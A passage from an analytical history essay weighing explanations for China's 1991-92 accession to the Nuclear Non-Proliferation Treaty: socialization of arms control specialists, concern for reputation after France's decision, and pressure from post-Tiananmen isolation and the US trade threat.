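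The second paragraph repeats Zhao Ziyang's 1984 pledge almost word for word but omits his criticism of the treaty as discriminatory. Instead, it supports the treaty's objectives, which it lists as preventing proliferation, speeding up disarmament and promoting peaceful nuclear cooperation.

The third and fourth paragraphs contain the demands, and most of what was left of the old case against the treaty.

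| Earlier objection | The statement of 1992 |
|---|---|
| The superpowers want a nuclear monopoly | Absent, along with the words "fraud" and "collusion" |
| The treaty restricts the weak and spares the strong | Milder: countries with the largest arsenals have "special obligations" to disarm |
| Large arsenals make other states want the bomb | Kept: only substantial disarmament can check proliferation "most effectively" |
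| Nuclear "protection" turns countries into protectorates | Absent, though states should bring home nuclear weapons they keep abroad |
| The nuclear powers make no promise about use | Kept in full, with a call for two international agreements |
| China had no part in the drafting | Absent, though a future disarmament conference should be "widely representative" |
| Every sovereign state has a right to the bomb | Reversed: China supports preventing proliferation |

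The statement preserved the objection about the use of nuclear weapons more fully than the others. In it, China asked for one agreement in which all nuclear powers would promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and another that would forbid using or threatening to use them against countries or zones without them. Li had asked Kaifu in August to help with the first. China had already made both promises, so it was asking the other nuclear powers to match its own declared policy.

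The statement's demands on disarmament are less even-handed. They distinguish between the countries with the largest arsenals and the other nuclear powers, which Article VI of the NPT does not do. The countries with the largest arsenals were to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons and to cut their stocks drastically. Once they had made real progress, all the nuclear powers could meet at a conference. Until then, China, which was still testing, would not have to do anything. China had complained for many years that the NPT divided states into two classes, but it was now proposing to divide the nuclear powers into two classes and place itself in the one with fewer obligations. The distinction was partly fair, since the American and Soviet arsenals had each been many times the size of China's.

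The remaining demands would also have required little of China. It called for all nuclear powers to respect nuclear-free zones, and it had already signed protocols to the treaties creating such zones in Latin America and the South Pacific. It kept no nuclear weapons on foreign soil. The last demand, for an end to the arms race in space, was addressed to "the major space powers", which in 1992 meant chiefly the United States and Russia.

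None of these demands limited China's obligations. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office listed the accession as made "with statement", whereas the same list has Czechoslovakia signing a European extradition treaty "with reservation". A reservation excludes or changes the effect of part of a treaty for the state that makes it. China's statement listed what other governments should do but set no conditions, as its spokesman had promised in August. Article I bound China in full from 9 March, whether or not the other nuclear powers met its demands.

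The fifth paragraph declares Taipei's signature and ratification void. This raised a minor legal problem because, read strictly, it left Taiwan with no NPT obligation to forgo nuclear weapons. Taipei had accepted that obligation by joining the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state. If its accession was void and Taiwan was a province of China, the island belonged to a nuclear-weapon state, which the NPT does not require to forgo nuclear weapons in any of its provinces. The United States avoided the problem by continuing to treat Taipei as bound by the treaty.

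## Had Chinese officials been socialized into the norm?

In 1963 Beijing argued that the more socialist countries had the bomb, the better, but its 1992 accession statement supported preventing the spread of nuclear weapons to anyone. Perhaps the people who handled the subject had changed their minds. By 1992 some Chinese diplomats, officers and weapons scientists had spent years meeting foreigners who took it for granted that nuclear weapons should not spread. Political scientists call it socialization when newcomers take on a group's norms, and some have looked for it in China's arms control policy.

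### Mimicking, social influence and persuasion

In *Social States* (2008), the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston examined how China behaved in international security institutions between 1980 and 2000. He tested three processes that might explain why a state would cooperate when doing so was not in its material power interests.

Officials are mimicking when they are new to an institution, unsure how things are done, and copy what others do. For example, a foreign ministry opens a disarmament office because other ministries have one, and its delegates pick up the others' vocabulary and procedures. If officials are mimicking, they should copy early, when they know least, and have little to say about why they are doing it.

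Social influence means that officials go along with a group to win its approval or avoid embarrassment, whether or not they agree with what they are doing. The telltale sign is a gap between what they say abroad and what they argue at home, and the pressure should grow with the size of the audience. Because social influence works through status, it fits better with explanations based on reputation than with those based on changed beliefs.

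Persuasion is the most demanding of the three. Persuaded officials find the argument for the norm convincing and would act on it without any reward or threat. They should therefore defend the norm inside their own government, where no foreigner is watching, and stick to it even when it harms other interests.

Material incentives can produce the same behaviour as any of these processes. If Washington offers reactors in return for a pledge, the pledge is poor evidence of belief. Johnston therefore looks for cooperation that material interests do not explain. In a 1996 article, he had asked whether Chinese arms control policy reflected learning or adaptation. A state may sign a treaty because it has adapted, pursuing its old goals by new means, or because it has learned, meaning that its officials have come to see the goals, or the world, differently.

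Johnston draws his evidence from forums and negotiations in which Chinese diplomats took part for years, including the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the talks on a comprehensive nuclear test ban, and the convention on conventional weapons. China's accession to the NPT is not one of his main cases, and it would be a difficult one. China was not negotiating the treaty's terms in 1991, and its specialists thought China would give up nothing by joining, so there was no obvious sacrifice for socialization to explain. But Medeiros cites a 1999 chapter by Johnston and Paul Evans for the claim that the American physicist Richard Garwin's arguments about the dangers of proliferation "apparently" played a key role in winning support for membership at the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics. The institute, in Beijing, does design and modelling work for China's nuclear weapons.

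### Where Chinese officials learned arms control

China's education in the subject began at the Conference on Disarmament, which it joined in 1980. This forum of 40 states grew out of a 1978 special session of the UN General Assembly, and its chairmanship rotated among all the members instead of being held by Washington and Moscow.

Once China was a member, it immediately needed people who could understand the papers under discussion and reply to them. In 1982 the Foreign Ministry set up its disarmament division with five officials, whose background was in international organizations generally. It also posted small teams to Geneva and New York. The following year it created the post of ambassador for disarmament, which gave China's delegate the same standing as his foreign colleagues. The first ambassador, Qian Jiadong, had no arms control experience, but he had been Zhou Enlai's secretary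 and senior leaders trusted him. Much of this looks like mimicking, since China was building the offices that other delegations already had.

The armed forces and the defence industry soon sent people too. From about 1982 the army's General Staff posted intelligence officers to Geneva to follow the talks and write analyses for senior commanders. The defence industry's information centre formed a working group of three to five people in 1983 and rotated its staff through the delegation. Pan Zhenqiang, a scholar at the army's National Defence University, served in Geneva in 1982, spent a year at Stanford at about the same time, and then made arms control part of his institute's research. Beijing had sent most of these people to watch the superpowers. Much of the early research in Chinese institutes consisted of translating Western writings or describing events.

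Weapons scientists came later. In October 1986 more than 50 specialists gathered at the seaside resort of Beidaihe for China's first large conference on arms control, but nobody from the nuclear weapons or aerospace establishments presented a paper. Regular contact with foreigners began for them in 1988, through two series of meetings:

- **The US National Academy of Sciences.** Prominent American scientists held a three-day dialogue with Chinese counterparts. Eight Chinese attended the first meeting and 28 attended the third, in 1992. The Chinese side included Qian Jiadong and Zhu Guangya, a famous nuclear physicist who headed the defence industry's science and technology committee.
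- **China-ISODARCO.** The Beijing weapons institute and a government think tank organized a conference every two years with the International School on Disarmament and Research on Conflicts, based in Rome. It drew 58 Chinese and 8 foreigners in 1988, 85 and 24 in 1992, and 97 and 50 in 2000.

A grant from the MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, helped pay for the 1988 conference. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, had helped the weapons institute with its first application to the foundation. In 1989 the Union of Concerned Scientists, another American group, added a summer symposium for younger researchers.

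The effect of these meetings on anyone's beliefs is much harder to establish. The first two ISODARCO conferences dealt with general subjects such as nuclear testing and deep cuts in arsenals. Medeiros admits that most of the evidence for their influence on Chinese research consists of coincidences in timing and participants' recollections. *Chinese perspectives on nuclear arms control* (1995), an article in *International Security*, made a stronger claim. It predicted that a "Western-influenced arms control community" would affect thinking in Beijing on a broad range of subjects, and it treated China's accession to the NPT as evidence that discussions with Americans had already had a concrete effect. But the accession is evidence for this explanation only if other evidence rules out the alternatives.

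Chinese specialists could also learn the foreigners' language without adopting their outlook. *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (Li and Zhao 2016) collects essays by Chinese experts, with an introduction by Li Bin, a physicist who had been one of von Hippel's first Chinese visitors at Princeton. Li writes that American analysts look for enemies with the capability and intent to do harm, while Chinese analysts worry more about dangerous situations, such as falling behind in military technology. Decades of meetings had not removed this difference. According to the volume, Beijing now regards proliferation as a growing danger but emphasizes its root causes, which recalls Beijing's old argument that large arsenals make other states want the bomb.

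### What the specialists argued

Chinese officials told Medeiros in interviews that the internal debate on joining began in late 1987 or early 1988. The Academy and ISODARCO meetings started only in 1988, so they can hardly have prompted it. The diplomats and officers who had been going to Geneva more likely did. Some arms control officials had noticed that China was refusing, on ideological grounds, to join a treaty whose main obligations it had already promised to observe. They concluded that membership would be "cost-free", evidently considering China's pledges but not its dealings with Pakistan.

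Several of the officials' arguments owed little to any change of belief. China had always said that the superpowers must disarm first, and now they had begun to. In 1985 Washington and Moscow declared that neither could win a nuclear war. In 1987 they signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and a treaty on strategic weapons seemed close. Medeiros found that these developments mattered especially to the Chinese military. This was adaptation, because officials could keep the old principle and say that circumstances now satisfied it.

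The nuclear industry supported membership for commercial reasons, because it wanted American reactors. Medeiros calls NPT membership a key condition for putting the 1985 cooperation agreement into effect, although the law Congress passed did not mention the treaty. Industry officials may have expected joining to help with the certification.

Chinese specialists also pointed to the treaty's growing membership. Egypt, Vietnam, North Korea and Saudi Arabia all joined in the 1980s, which made it hard to keep calling the treaty a superpower imposition on the Third World. This may have convinced some officials that the bargain was fairer than they had thought. It may equally have made them want to join because others had, or worry about how China looked outside the treaty.

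The best published sign of persuasion is an article that Colonel Zou Yunhua, a prominent arms control expert in the Chinese army, wrote in the spring of 1990, more than a year before Li Peng's announcement. Zou wrote that the treaty had played an important role in limiting the number of states close to building a bomb and in slowing their progress. Zou also warned that civilian nuclear technology could serve weapons programs, that much of the necessary equipment was on sale around the world, and that weapon designs were leaking. The last warning is odd because China had very probably given Pakistan a design. Still, a serving colonel was crediting the treaty with real achievements before China had joined it.

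Another Chinese writer, Yu Zhiyong, argued in June 1988 that the treaty would help restrain potential nuclear states in East Asia. Medeiros gives Japan and Taiwan as examples. Zhou Enlai had worried about a Japanese bomb in the early 1970s, so the goal was not new, but Yu saw the treaty as a way to achieve it. Officials who accepted his argument had learned that the treaty was useful, but they had not necessarily changed their view of what China should want.

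When Heilmann asked Sha Zukang whether Iraq's secret nuclear program had weakened Chinese trust in the treaty, Sha said no. He could not remember the matter and reasoned that it must not have been very important. He then talked about Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor, which took place a decade before inspectors uncovered the program. One official's failure to remember is weak evidence. But the Iraqi discovery was the most alarming proliferation news of 1991, and an official who had come to support the treaty because of the danger of proliferation would probably remember it.

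China's weapons designers also gave up nothing by supporting the NPT, but the comprehensive test ban, which China signed in 1996, affected their work. Gill and Medeiros's *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* describes it as the first time China agreed multilaterally to cap its own weapons capabilities under verifiable conditions. China's military and scientific community had deep reservations, and the paper attributes the decision largely to international pressure and concern for China's image, which Johnston would call social influence. Even after at least eight years of meetings with foreign scientists, persuasion was apparently not enough to get the weapons establishment to accept a treaty that constrained its work.

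### The fight over 25 years

The 1995 decision on extending the NPT offered a better opportunity to see what Chinese officials believed. Article X required the treaty's members to meet 25 years after it entered into force and decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The United States, Russia, Britain and France wanted an indefinite extension. Egypt and Mexico, backed by much of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, wanted 25 years at most. They objected that an indefinite treaty would let the nuclear powers keep their weapons indefinitely.

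Sha told Heilmann that he had worked with American diplomats for almost three years towards the treaty's indefinite extension, and had taken for granted that Beijing would support it. Late in the preparations, while he was serving abroad, supporters of a 25-year extension won the debate in Beijing. Sha says the news shocked him, and that he got the decision reversed after the delegation arrived in New York.

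Sha describes the quarrel as one between "old school" and "new school" views. Supporters of a 25-year extension argued, much as *People's Daily* had in 1968, that the treaty justified the five powers' possession of nuclear weapons and that rich countries had not kept their promises on peaceful nuclear energy. Both sides nevertheless agreed that the treaty should continue because it worked. As Sha puts it, "No new nuclear states emerged." That is a strange claim from a Chinese official, given China's help to Pakistan's nuclear weapons program, but the agreement is evidence of how far opinion had moved since 1978, when the party's newspaper was still calling the treaty a conspiracy.

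Sha says that he used three arguments to change the decision. The first concerned China's ties with developing countries. He had read the latest statement of the Non-Aligned Movement closely and found no language that made 25 years the only option. Many small, poor countries that had excellent relations with China were sponsoring the resolution for indefinite extension. China had a consistent policy of not working against the wishes of such countries, so he argued that opposing them would be "politically wrong". This was a calculation about China's standing among its friends, and it would have equally supported a 25-year extension if the same countries had sponsored one.

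He also argued that a 25-year limit would send the wrong message, because other governments could start preparing at once and possess nuclear weapons legally by 2020. "Nuclear proliferation is not in anyone's interest," he said, "certainly not a nuclear-weapon state's." Chinese officials had claimed for years that the superpowers' arsenals caused proliferation, but Sha was now telling his colleagues that the nuclear powers would not disarm while other countries were acquiring the bomb. By his account, he said this in a private argument within his own government, which is where one would look for persuasion under Johnston's framework.

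Even here, belief in the norm and self-interest would have led China to the same position, because as a nuclear power it gained from keeping the number of such powers small. The reasoning is also strongest against a single 25-year extension. It is much weaker against a series of 25-year extensions, another of the options, because the treaty would not then have been due to end in 2020.

Sha's last argument to his colleagues was that indefinite extension was practically settled. The treaty had 178 members, a simple majority could extend it, and more than 90 were already sponsoring indefinite extension. Even a government that cared nothing about proliferation could sensibly have accepted this argument to avoid a pointless defeat.

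Sha chose these arguments for his listeners, so they are better evidence of what he thought would move Beijing than of what he believed. He evidently did not expect the danger of proliferation to be enough. His conduct is stronger evidence that he had been persuaded himself, because he contested a decision his government had already made. But he also told Heilmann that he felt he owed an explanation to the American diplomats he had worked with for so long. His embarrassment in front of these foreign colleagues was a form of social influence, even if he sincerely agreed with them.

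This account rests on one participant's memory, 21 years after the event. Sha said he had never told the story before, and he gives himself the central role. He also misremembered the year China joined the IAEA as 1980 instead of 1984. His claim that Beijing had settled on 25 years is perhaps the most believable part, because it does not flatter his government. It is harder to trust that his three arguments reversed the decision, since other people may have been pressing for the same result.

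If Beijing did decide on a 25-year extension in 1995, Chinese leaders cannot have been wholly convinced in 1991 that the treaty deserved to be permanent. They might still have believed in non-proliferation. Mexico also opposed indefinite extension, in order to press the nuclear powers to disarm. But the episode counts against the idea that China joined because its leaders had come to see the treaty as the other four nuclear powers saw it. Sha treats the 1995 conference as a turning point, after which China and the United States worked together against proliferation. On that account, much of the learning came from being a member of the treaty, too late to explain why China joined.

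### Too few and too junior?

Even if the specialists believed what they wrote, the party leadership very probably made the decision on the NPT, and no available record shows that any of the specialists was present when it was made. The Foreign Ministry's disarmament division, part of a larger department for international organizations, had started with five people and still had only about 15 diplomats when it became a full department in 1997. During the 1980s, Medeiros writes, experts from different agencies met only occasionally, usually because the government needed a position for a coming conference. The defence industry's group of senior arms control experts, which brought 10 to 20 of them together regularly, dates from the early 1990s.

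The reply is that experts can matter by having a case ready when leaders need one. A precedent was Zhuang Qubing's analysis of President Reagan's plan for defences against nuclear missiles, published in a Chinese journal in 1984. The article had begun as an internal study that Zhao Ziyang had requested. Zhuang was a specialist with no power to decide policy, but his arguments became the basis of China's official position.

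Something similar could have happened with the NPT. By the summer of 1991 the specialists had been arguing for membership for more than three years, and Zou had published much of their case. Leaders who wanted to abandon a Mao-era position could say that the superpowers had started to disarm, that the developing countries had joined, and that China would be promising little it had not already promised. The accession statement's regard for the wishes of countries without nuclear weapons fits this reasoning, though no known draft connects the two.

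The long delay makes it harder to argue that persuasion brought China into the treaty. If the arguments were strong enough, they should have worked sooner, but in August 1990 Beijing would only send observers to Geneva. Medeiros thinks senior leaders came round because they wanted to escape isolation after Tiananmen. The specialists' influence is easier to see in the agencies below the leadership, which might have resisted. By Medeiros's account, the military had accepted that the superpower arms race was easing, the weapons institute had taken Garwin's warnings seriously, and the nuclear industry hoped for American reactors. Each therefore had its own reason to support the treaty before China's leaders announced that it would join.

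## Did China join to protect its reputation?

According to the reputation explanation, staying outside the treaty had by 1991 made China look irresponsible, and its leaders joined because they cared about the opinion of the governments that saw it that way. They could have done so even if they doubted that the treaty was fair or useful. But for this explanation to be right, they must have known that staying out was hurting China's standing, and minded this more than they had in the 1980s.

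Nanthasakunkan's *China and Nuclear Non-proliferation Treaty* (2010), a master's thesis at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, argues that China joined to restore its image as a responsible major power. It blames the damage to that image since the late 1980s on China's nuclear dealings with Iran, Pakistan and Algeria, talk of a "China threat", China's own nuclear development and France's accession. France, however, acceded five months after China, so only its earlier promise to join can have mattered. Joining also did little to answer complaints about China's own arsenal, which the treaty allowed it to keep. The dealings with other countries are a more plausible source of embarrassment. The Algerian reactor had been in the newspapers since April 1991, and joining the treaty was an obvious way to reassure governments that wondered what else China was selling.

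### Whose opinion mattered?

Western governments and Japan were the most vocal audience. A British letter to the Japanese, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's file for 1991, said that both should keep pushing China towards "a more responsible approach" to proliferation. It counted China's apparent willingness to consider joining the treaty among the "dividends" of international pressure. These governments praised the decision to join once Li Peng had announced it. Kaifu told Jiang Zemin that he wanted to "praise this highly", according to Hashimoto, and the British government told Parliament that it was "an important step" (Hansard (1991)). But they also controlled loans, technology and official visits, so a Chinese leader who sought their good opinion may have done so to get those.

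The other nuclear powers could treat China as an equal or as a problem to manage. They were also the other permanent members of the UN Security Council, and in 1991 the five began to discuss limits on arms sales. Li was sensitive about China's role in these talks. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, the Chinese side told Kaifu that China had attended a recent meeting in Paris "not as an arms exporter but as a permanent member of the Security Council". This distinction was about rank and did not change what China sold. A permanent member that rejected the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons had a weaker claim to help make the rules.

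Developing countries could give China votes at the UN and support its claim to speak for the Third World. Sha Zukang told Heilmann that they tended to regard all the nuclear powers, including China, as "bad guys", and that China tried to show it was better than the others. For a long time it could do this without joining the NPT. The Los Angeles Times' *China Joins Pacific Nuclear-Free Pact but May Reconsider* reported that when China signed the protocols to the South Pacific treaty in 1987, the United States and France had refused to sign and Britain was still studying them. China's ambassador to Fiji used the occasion to remind the other big powers of their "special responsibility". China probably looked more responsible to the small Pacific states than the United States and France did, although it remained outside the NPT.

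### The effect of France's decision

According to the Los Angeles Times, about 135 countries had signed the treaty by August 1991, in addition to the five nuclear powers, counting France and China as future members. That number had been growing slowly for years, but China's position among the five changed suddenly that summer.

The Los Angeles Times wrote in *After 2 Decades, France to Sign Nuclear Weapons Pact* (1991) that France's decision "isolates China" because it left China as the only major nuclear power that had not agreed to the treaty. The article listed Algeria, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa as the other important holdouts. Being grouped with these countries was awkward for Beijing. A Chinese delegate had singled out Israel and South Africa ten years earlier as states that must not have the bomb, and Western governments were complaining about China's sales to Algeria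 and Pakistan.

About two weeks after the French announcement, China told the United States that it was "seriously considering" signing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China May Sign Pact Curbing A-Arms Spread, U.S. Official Says*. At a press conference, Reginald Bartholomew, the American official who was visiting Beijing, compared China with the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which had signed, and France, which now intended to. Li announced China's decision within ten weeks of the French announcement.

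France also offered a model of how to join without much loss of face. It too had attacked the treaty as an arrangement between the superpowers, but had voluntarily honoured the terms since at least 1976. It sent its first observers to a meeting of members in 1989, a year before China did. The journalist Claire Tréan wrote in *Le Monde* that joining would put "no new constraint on France", and that the government was counting on it to give French statements on disarmament more weight. This is a journalist's reading of French policy, but Chinese leaders could have made the same calculation about their own reputation. Li told Kaifu that China was already carrying out the treaty in effect, which is close to what the French had been saying.

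China had similarly followed the other nuclear powers in 1985. The United States, Britain and France already allowed the IAEA to inspect some of their civilian plants, and that summer the Soviet Union admitted inspectors for the first time. China offered to open some of its plants the next month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. Western diplomats saw the offer as a way to build confidence in a country with ambitious plans for nuclear power, so China also had a commercial reason to make it. Both times, China moved soon after becoming the last holdout among the five nuclear powers, though two cases are limited evidence.

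China was already moving towards the treaty before the French announcement. Its specialists had been debating membership since 1987 or 1988, and it had sent observers to Geneva in 1990. It joined the seabed treaty in February 1991, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *In the Nuclear Field*, about three months before France's announcement. France therefore probably affected when China decided to join more than whether it did. Both governments may also have been reacting to the decline of the Cold War. The Los Angeles Times explained that this decline had weakened the French case for a separate nuclear force between the superpowers. China had long presented itself as independent of both superpowers, so the change affected it too.

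### Why did shame not work earlier?

Well over 100 states belonged to the treaty throughout the 1980s, but China stayed out. If the size of the membership alone were enough to embarrass a government into joining, China would likely have joined then. The few states that joined in 1990 and 1991 hardly changed the total.

The timing of the French decision is the best reply to this objection. As long as France stayed outside the treaty, anyone who called China irresponsible for refusing to join had to explain why the same did not apply to a Western democracy. The comparison was never exact, since France had promised in 1968 to behave like a member and China made no such pledge until the 1980s. But it gave Beijing some protection from this criticism until France decided to join in June 1991.

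The growing number of developing countries in the treaty explains less, because most of them had joined long before. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nonproliferation Treaty Crucial in Post-Cold-War World* observed in June 1991 that the treaty had won wide support among states without nuclear weapons even though the superpowers had been slow to disarm. So China's claim to be staying out on behalf of developing countries was already weak in the 1980s. The accessions of old friends such as Tanzania and Zambia weakened it further, but they can't have surprised China much.

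Another possible reply is that cuts in the superpowers' arsenals had taken away China's main excuse. Sha himself gives this explanation, telling Heilmann that China changed its position "because the trend was very clear". By "the trend" he meant the agreements that the superpowers and their two military blocs had reached, not the growing number of countries joining the treaty. "China is a big country," he continued. "We should at least show our willingness." He also thought China should reserve some of its points.

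Sha describes a motive slightly different from shame. In his account, a big country is expected to contribute when the other big countries are contributing. This still concerns how others see China, but it also suggests some pride in being one of the countries that matter. His account is limited evidence of what moved the leadership in 1991, because he was explaining the outlook Chinese diplomats took to the 1995 conference and did not separate it from the decision to join. He had worked on disarmament since the mid-1980s, but the senior arms control posts listed in the European Leadership Network's *Sha Zukang* all date from 1995 or later.

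The arms cuts also left China free to keep accusing the superpowers of hypocrisy. George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty on 31 July 1991, ten days before Li's announcement. According to the Atomic Archive, it called for eliminating almost half of the warheads carried by ballistic missiles. But in 1971 Qiao Guanhua, who led Beijing's first delegation to the UN General Assembly, had said there that a pledge of no first use would be "a strict test" of whether the superpowers really wanted disarmament, according to Li and Zhao's volume. The United States had still not made that pledge in 1991, and Chinese leaders could have cited this as a reason to stay out. The arms cuts made it easier for them to drop the old argument if they already wanted to.

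Sha also attributes the slow change to China having once had little standing with the West to lose. He says the West had isolated China for decades, and Beijing at first saw the IAEA as a "watchdog" for the developed countries. Deng Xiaoping's opening gave China relations with practically all the major powers, which "changed China's mind in a way". A government that hardly deals with its critics has little reason to fear their disapproval. This helps to explain why nobody could have shamed China into signing in 1968, but not why China still delayed after the opening began in the late 1970s.

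China's critics probably caused part of that delay. In the 1980s Washington, which also wanted China's help against the Soviet Union, accepted less than membership, so China could win approval with smaller steps. By 1991 China had taken most of those steps, and American, Japanese and British officials were asking it to join the treaty.

### Standing, or what standing brings?

Governments want a good reputation partly because a country that others consider responsible can more easily borrow money, buy reactors and host foreign leaders. If Chinese leaders wanted only these benefits, reputation was a means to them, and China joined out of self-interest. Reputation was a motive in its own right if they also disliked being the odd one out among the five nuclear-weapon states.

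The best evidence would be minutes of the leadership's discussions in June and July 1991. If the leaders talked about loans and reactors, that would suggest they joined for material benefits, whereas talk of China's rank or France's decision would suggest a concern for standing. Without such minutes, one can look for cases where the two motives would have led China to act differently. A government that values standing for its own sake should sometimes seek approval when nobody is offering a reward, and should give up something to get it. It should also prefer public commitments to private ones, because a private promise to Washington might secure American reactors but would do nothing for China's image elsewhere.

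By 1991 China had become more willing to make its non-proliferation promises public. In 1985 it had refused to sign the American summary of its promises and had wanted it kept secret. In 1991 it announced publicly, and without conditions, that it would join a treaty with about 140 members. China seems to have wanted a wider audience, though it could not have joined without a public announcement.

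The Japanese records suggest that China did not join to protect its reputation. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, Li announced the decision at the meeting where he welcomed Japan's yen loans and praised its efforts to have the Western measures removed. He does not say in any of the published records of the visit that China needed to look responsible. Jiang's remark about Li's trust in Kaifu made the announcement sound like a favour to one government. Kaifu seems to have taken it that way, since his message in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's file thanks China for a "timely announcement". Few governments admit to being embarrassed, however, so Chinese leaders may have cared about China's standing without mentioning it to a visitor.

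China was much less accommodating when winning approval would have required bigger concessions. Kaifu appealed to China's reputation when he told Li that handling democracy and human rights positively would "add weight to China's position". Li answered that democracy had to suit China's circumstances and that reform must not disturb social stability. Japan and Britain had also both asked for China's support on the UN arms register, but China refused to take part in the General Assembly's vote, as the British letter complained. Years later, Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the 1995 NPT conference, told Sha that China should set an example by disarming first. Sha considered him a close friend but still refused, saying the superpowers had to go first.

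These refusals suggest that China's leaders would make only modest sacrifices for its reputation, not that they were indifferent to it. The specialists had told them that joining the NPT would require giving up almost nothing. It is therefore hard to tell the two motives apart, because even a slight wish for approval could have been enough reason to join.

Later Chinese statements about responsibility do not settle the question either. In a defence white paper of March 2011, quoted in an NTI chronology, the government said that China "consistently deals with non-proliferation issues in a highly responsible manner". The government clearly wanted to be seen as a responsible power by then, but China had been a member of the treaty for nineteen years and may have come to value that image after joining.

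Medeiros's later book gives more weight to American diplomacy. He argues that it played a "significant and enduring role" in China's recognition of the dangers of proliferation and in its change of conduct, according to *Reluctant Restraint*, the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of the book. His argument covers a much longer period than 1991, and it is partly compatible with a concern for reputation, since American diplomats were among those whose disapproval China had to weigh. But they could also offer rewards and threaten penalties, which can influence even a government that doesn't care about its image. The timing doesn't distinguish between the two influences, because France's announcement and Bartholomew's visit to Beijing came in the same month.

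## Did isolation after Tiananmen push China to join?

American rewards and penalties had more influence on China after the night of 3 June 1989, when troops clearing Tiananmen Square in Beijing killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. Western governments and Japan imposed sanctions. Medeiros calls the wish to end this isolation the "proximate cause" of China's decision to join the NPT, meaning that it persuaded senior leaders after the specialists' arguments had failed to.

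### The sanctions

The United States stopped arms sales to China, banned high-level visits, and suspended the loans and guarantees that supported American business there. It also blocked a planned relaxation of Western controls on technology exports. The European Community stopped arms sales and broke off ministerial contacts, and the World Bank put off new loans. Japan, which according to Medeiros supplied about 70 per cent of China's development aid, suspended much of it.

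Europe and Japan had lifted most of their measures against China by the summer of 1991. The European Community lifted nearly all of its measures except the arms embargo in October 1990, Japan resumed its loans soon afterwards, and the French foreign minister, Roland Dumas, visited Beijing in April 1991.

Washington had never kept strictly to its own ban on visits. President Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, went to Beijing twice in 1989 on secretly arranged trips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Baker to Visit China; 'We Have Some Real Problems'*. But in June 1991, after parts of China's M-11 missile had turned up in Pakistan, Bush imposed new sanctions, suspending sales of satellite parts and high-speed computers to China. So when Chinese leaders decided to join the treaty, their isolation from Europe and Japan was ending, but their quarrel with the United States was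 getting worse.

China had also lost much of its value to Washington. Since the 1970s the two governments had set aside disputes over security, trade and human rights to work together against the Soviet Union. Medeiros places the end of this "grand bargain" after the Soviet Union's dissolution, too late to affect China's decision to join, but the Soviet threat had been shrinking for several years by then, and Americans had noticed. In November 1991, *America-China Policy* (Brick 1991), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued for keeping up relations with China but said that with "the Soviet Union deflated" no country stood more brazenly than China for values Americans found abhorrent.

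Isolation could have led Chinese leaders either to offer accession as a goodwill gesture to governments that were ready to restore relations, or to concede it to a government that was threatening to isolate China further.

### A gift to Kaifu?

China's choice to give Kaifu its promise to join the treaty suggests that it was meant as a gift to him. Kaifu was the first G7 leader to visit since the killings, though Dumas and other ministers had come before him and John Major followed within a month. Japan had moved ahead of its allies in restoring relations, and Kaifu needed to show that this had produced results. China's promise was a good result for a country that had suffered two nuclear attacks.

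Li Peng also benefited from the visit. He told Kaifu that relations between the two countries "have returned to normal", and they discussed roughly $6 billion in Japanese assistance. But Japan had resumed lending and agreed to the visit before Li made his announcement, so accession can't have been the reason for either. At most it was a way of thanking Japan and encouraging it to continue.

China may also have told Kaifu first because the Americans had asked most insistently, and announcing the decision to an American visitor would have looked like giving in. This is a guess, since no Chinese record gives the reason.

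Chinese leaders had used cooperation to win back access before. In November 1990, China abstained when the UN Security Council authorized force against Iraq, which Medeiros counts among the first steps in China's campaign against isolation. Bush received Foreign Minister Qian Qichen in Washington that month. The campaign also extended to China's neighbours. On the day of Li's announcement, China and Vietnam issued a joint communiqué on restoring normal relations, and Li told Kaifu that China had opened its ports to goods for Mongolia, according to the Los Angeles Times.

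A gift to Japan could help China only to a limited extent, because Japan would not improve relations with China much faster than the United States did. In October 1991 a Japanese diplomat in Washington told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that his country's relations with China "cannot go forward too much" while relations between China and the United States were stuck.

### The threat to trade

The most serious American threat was to China's exports. Most countries had most-favored-nation (MFN) status in the United States, which meant ordinary low tariffs. Under the Trade Act of 1974, communist countries could have this status only if they allowed free emigration or the president waived that requirement, and he had to renew the waiver every year. Bush renewed China's waiver on 29 May 1991, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Extending to the People's Republic of China Renewal of Nondiscriminatory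 Treatment* (1991).

Many members of Congress wanted to end China's MFN status or attach conditions to it. China was running a $10 billion trade surplus with the United States, and Representative Gerald Solomon, a New York Republican, said that "the MFN gravy train for China should stop", according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Rebuffs Bush on China's Trade Benefits*. In July the House of Representatives passed his resolution to end the status. It also voted 313 to 112 for a bill by Nancy Pelosi, a California Democrat, that attached conditions to renewal in 1992, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. That was well over the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and Bush's advisers had already said in the White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* (1991) that they would recommend one. Keeping tariffs on Chinese goods low therefore depended on about a third of the Senate voting to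 sustain a veto.

Pelosi's bill required China to give assurances that it was not helping, and would not help, any non-nuclear state acquire nuclear explosives. A month after the House vote, Li announced that China would join the NPT. Joining would make that assurance a treaty obligation, so the announcement was at least relevant to the bill.

The version that negotiators from both houses agreed on in November would have been harder to satisfy. Under the House of Representatives' *United States-China Act of 1991* (1991), the president could not renew MFN status in 1992 unless China had accounted for and released people it had jailed over the 1989 protests. China also had to make "overall significant progress" on human rights, trade and weapons proliferation. It would have to follow the nuclear export standards of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states have export rules that go beyond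 the NPT, and show that it was not helping anyone build nuclear weapons. The bill did not call for China to join the NPT.

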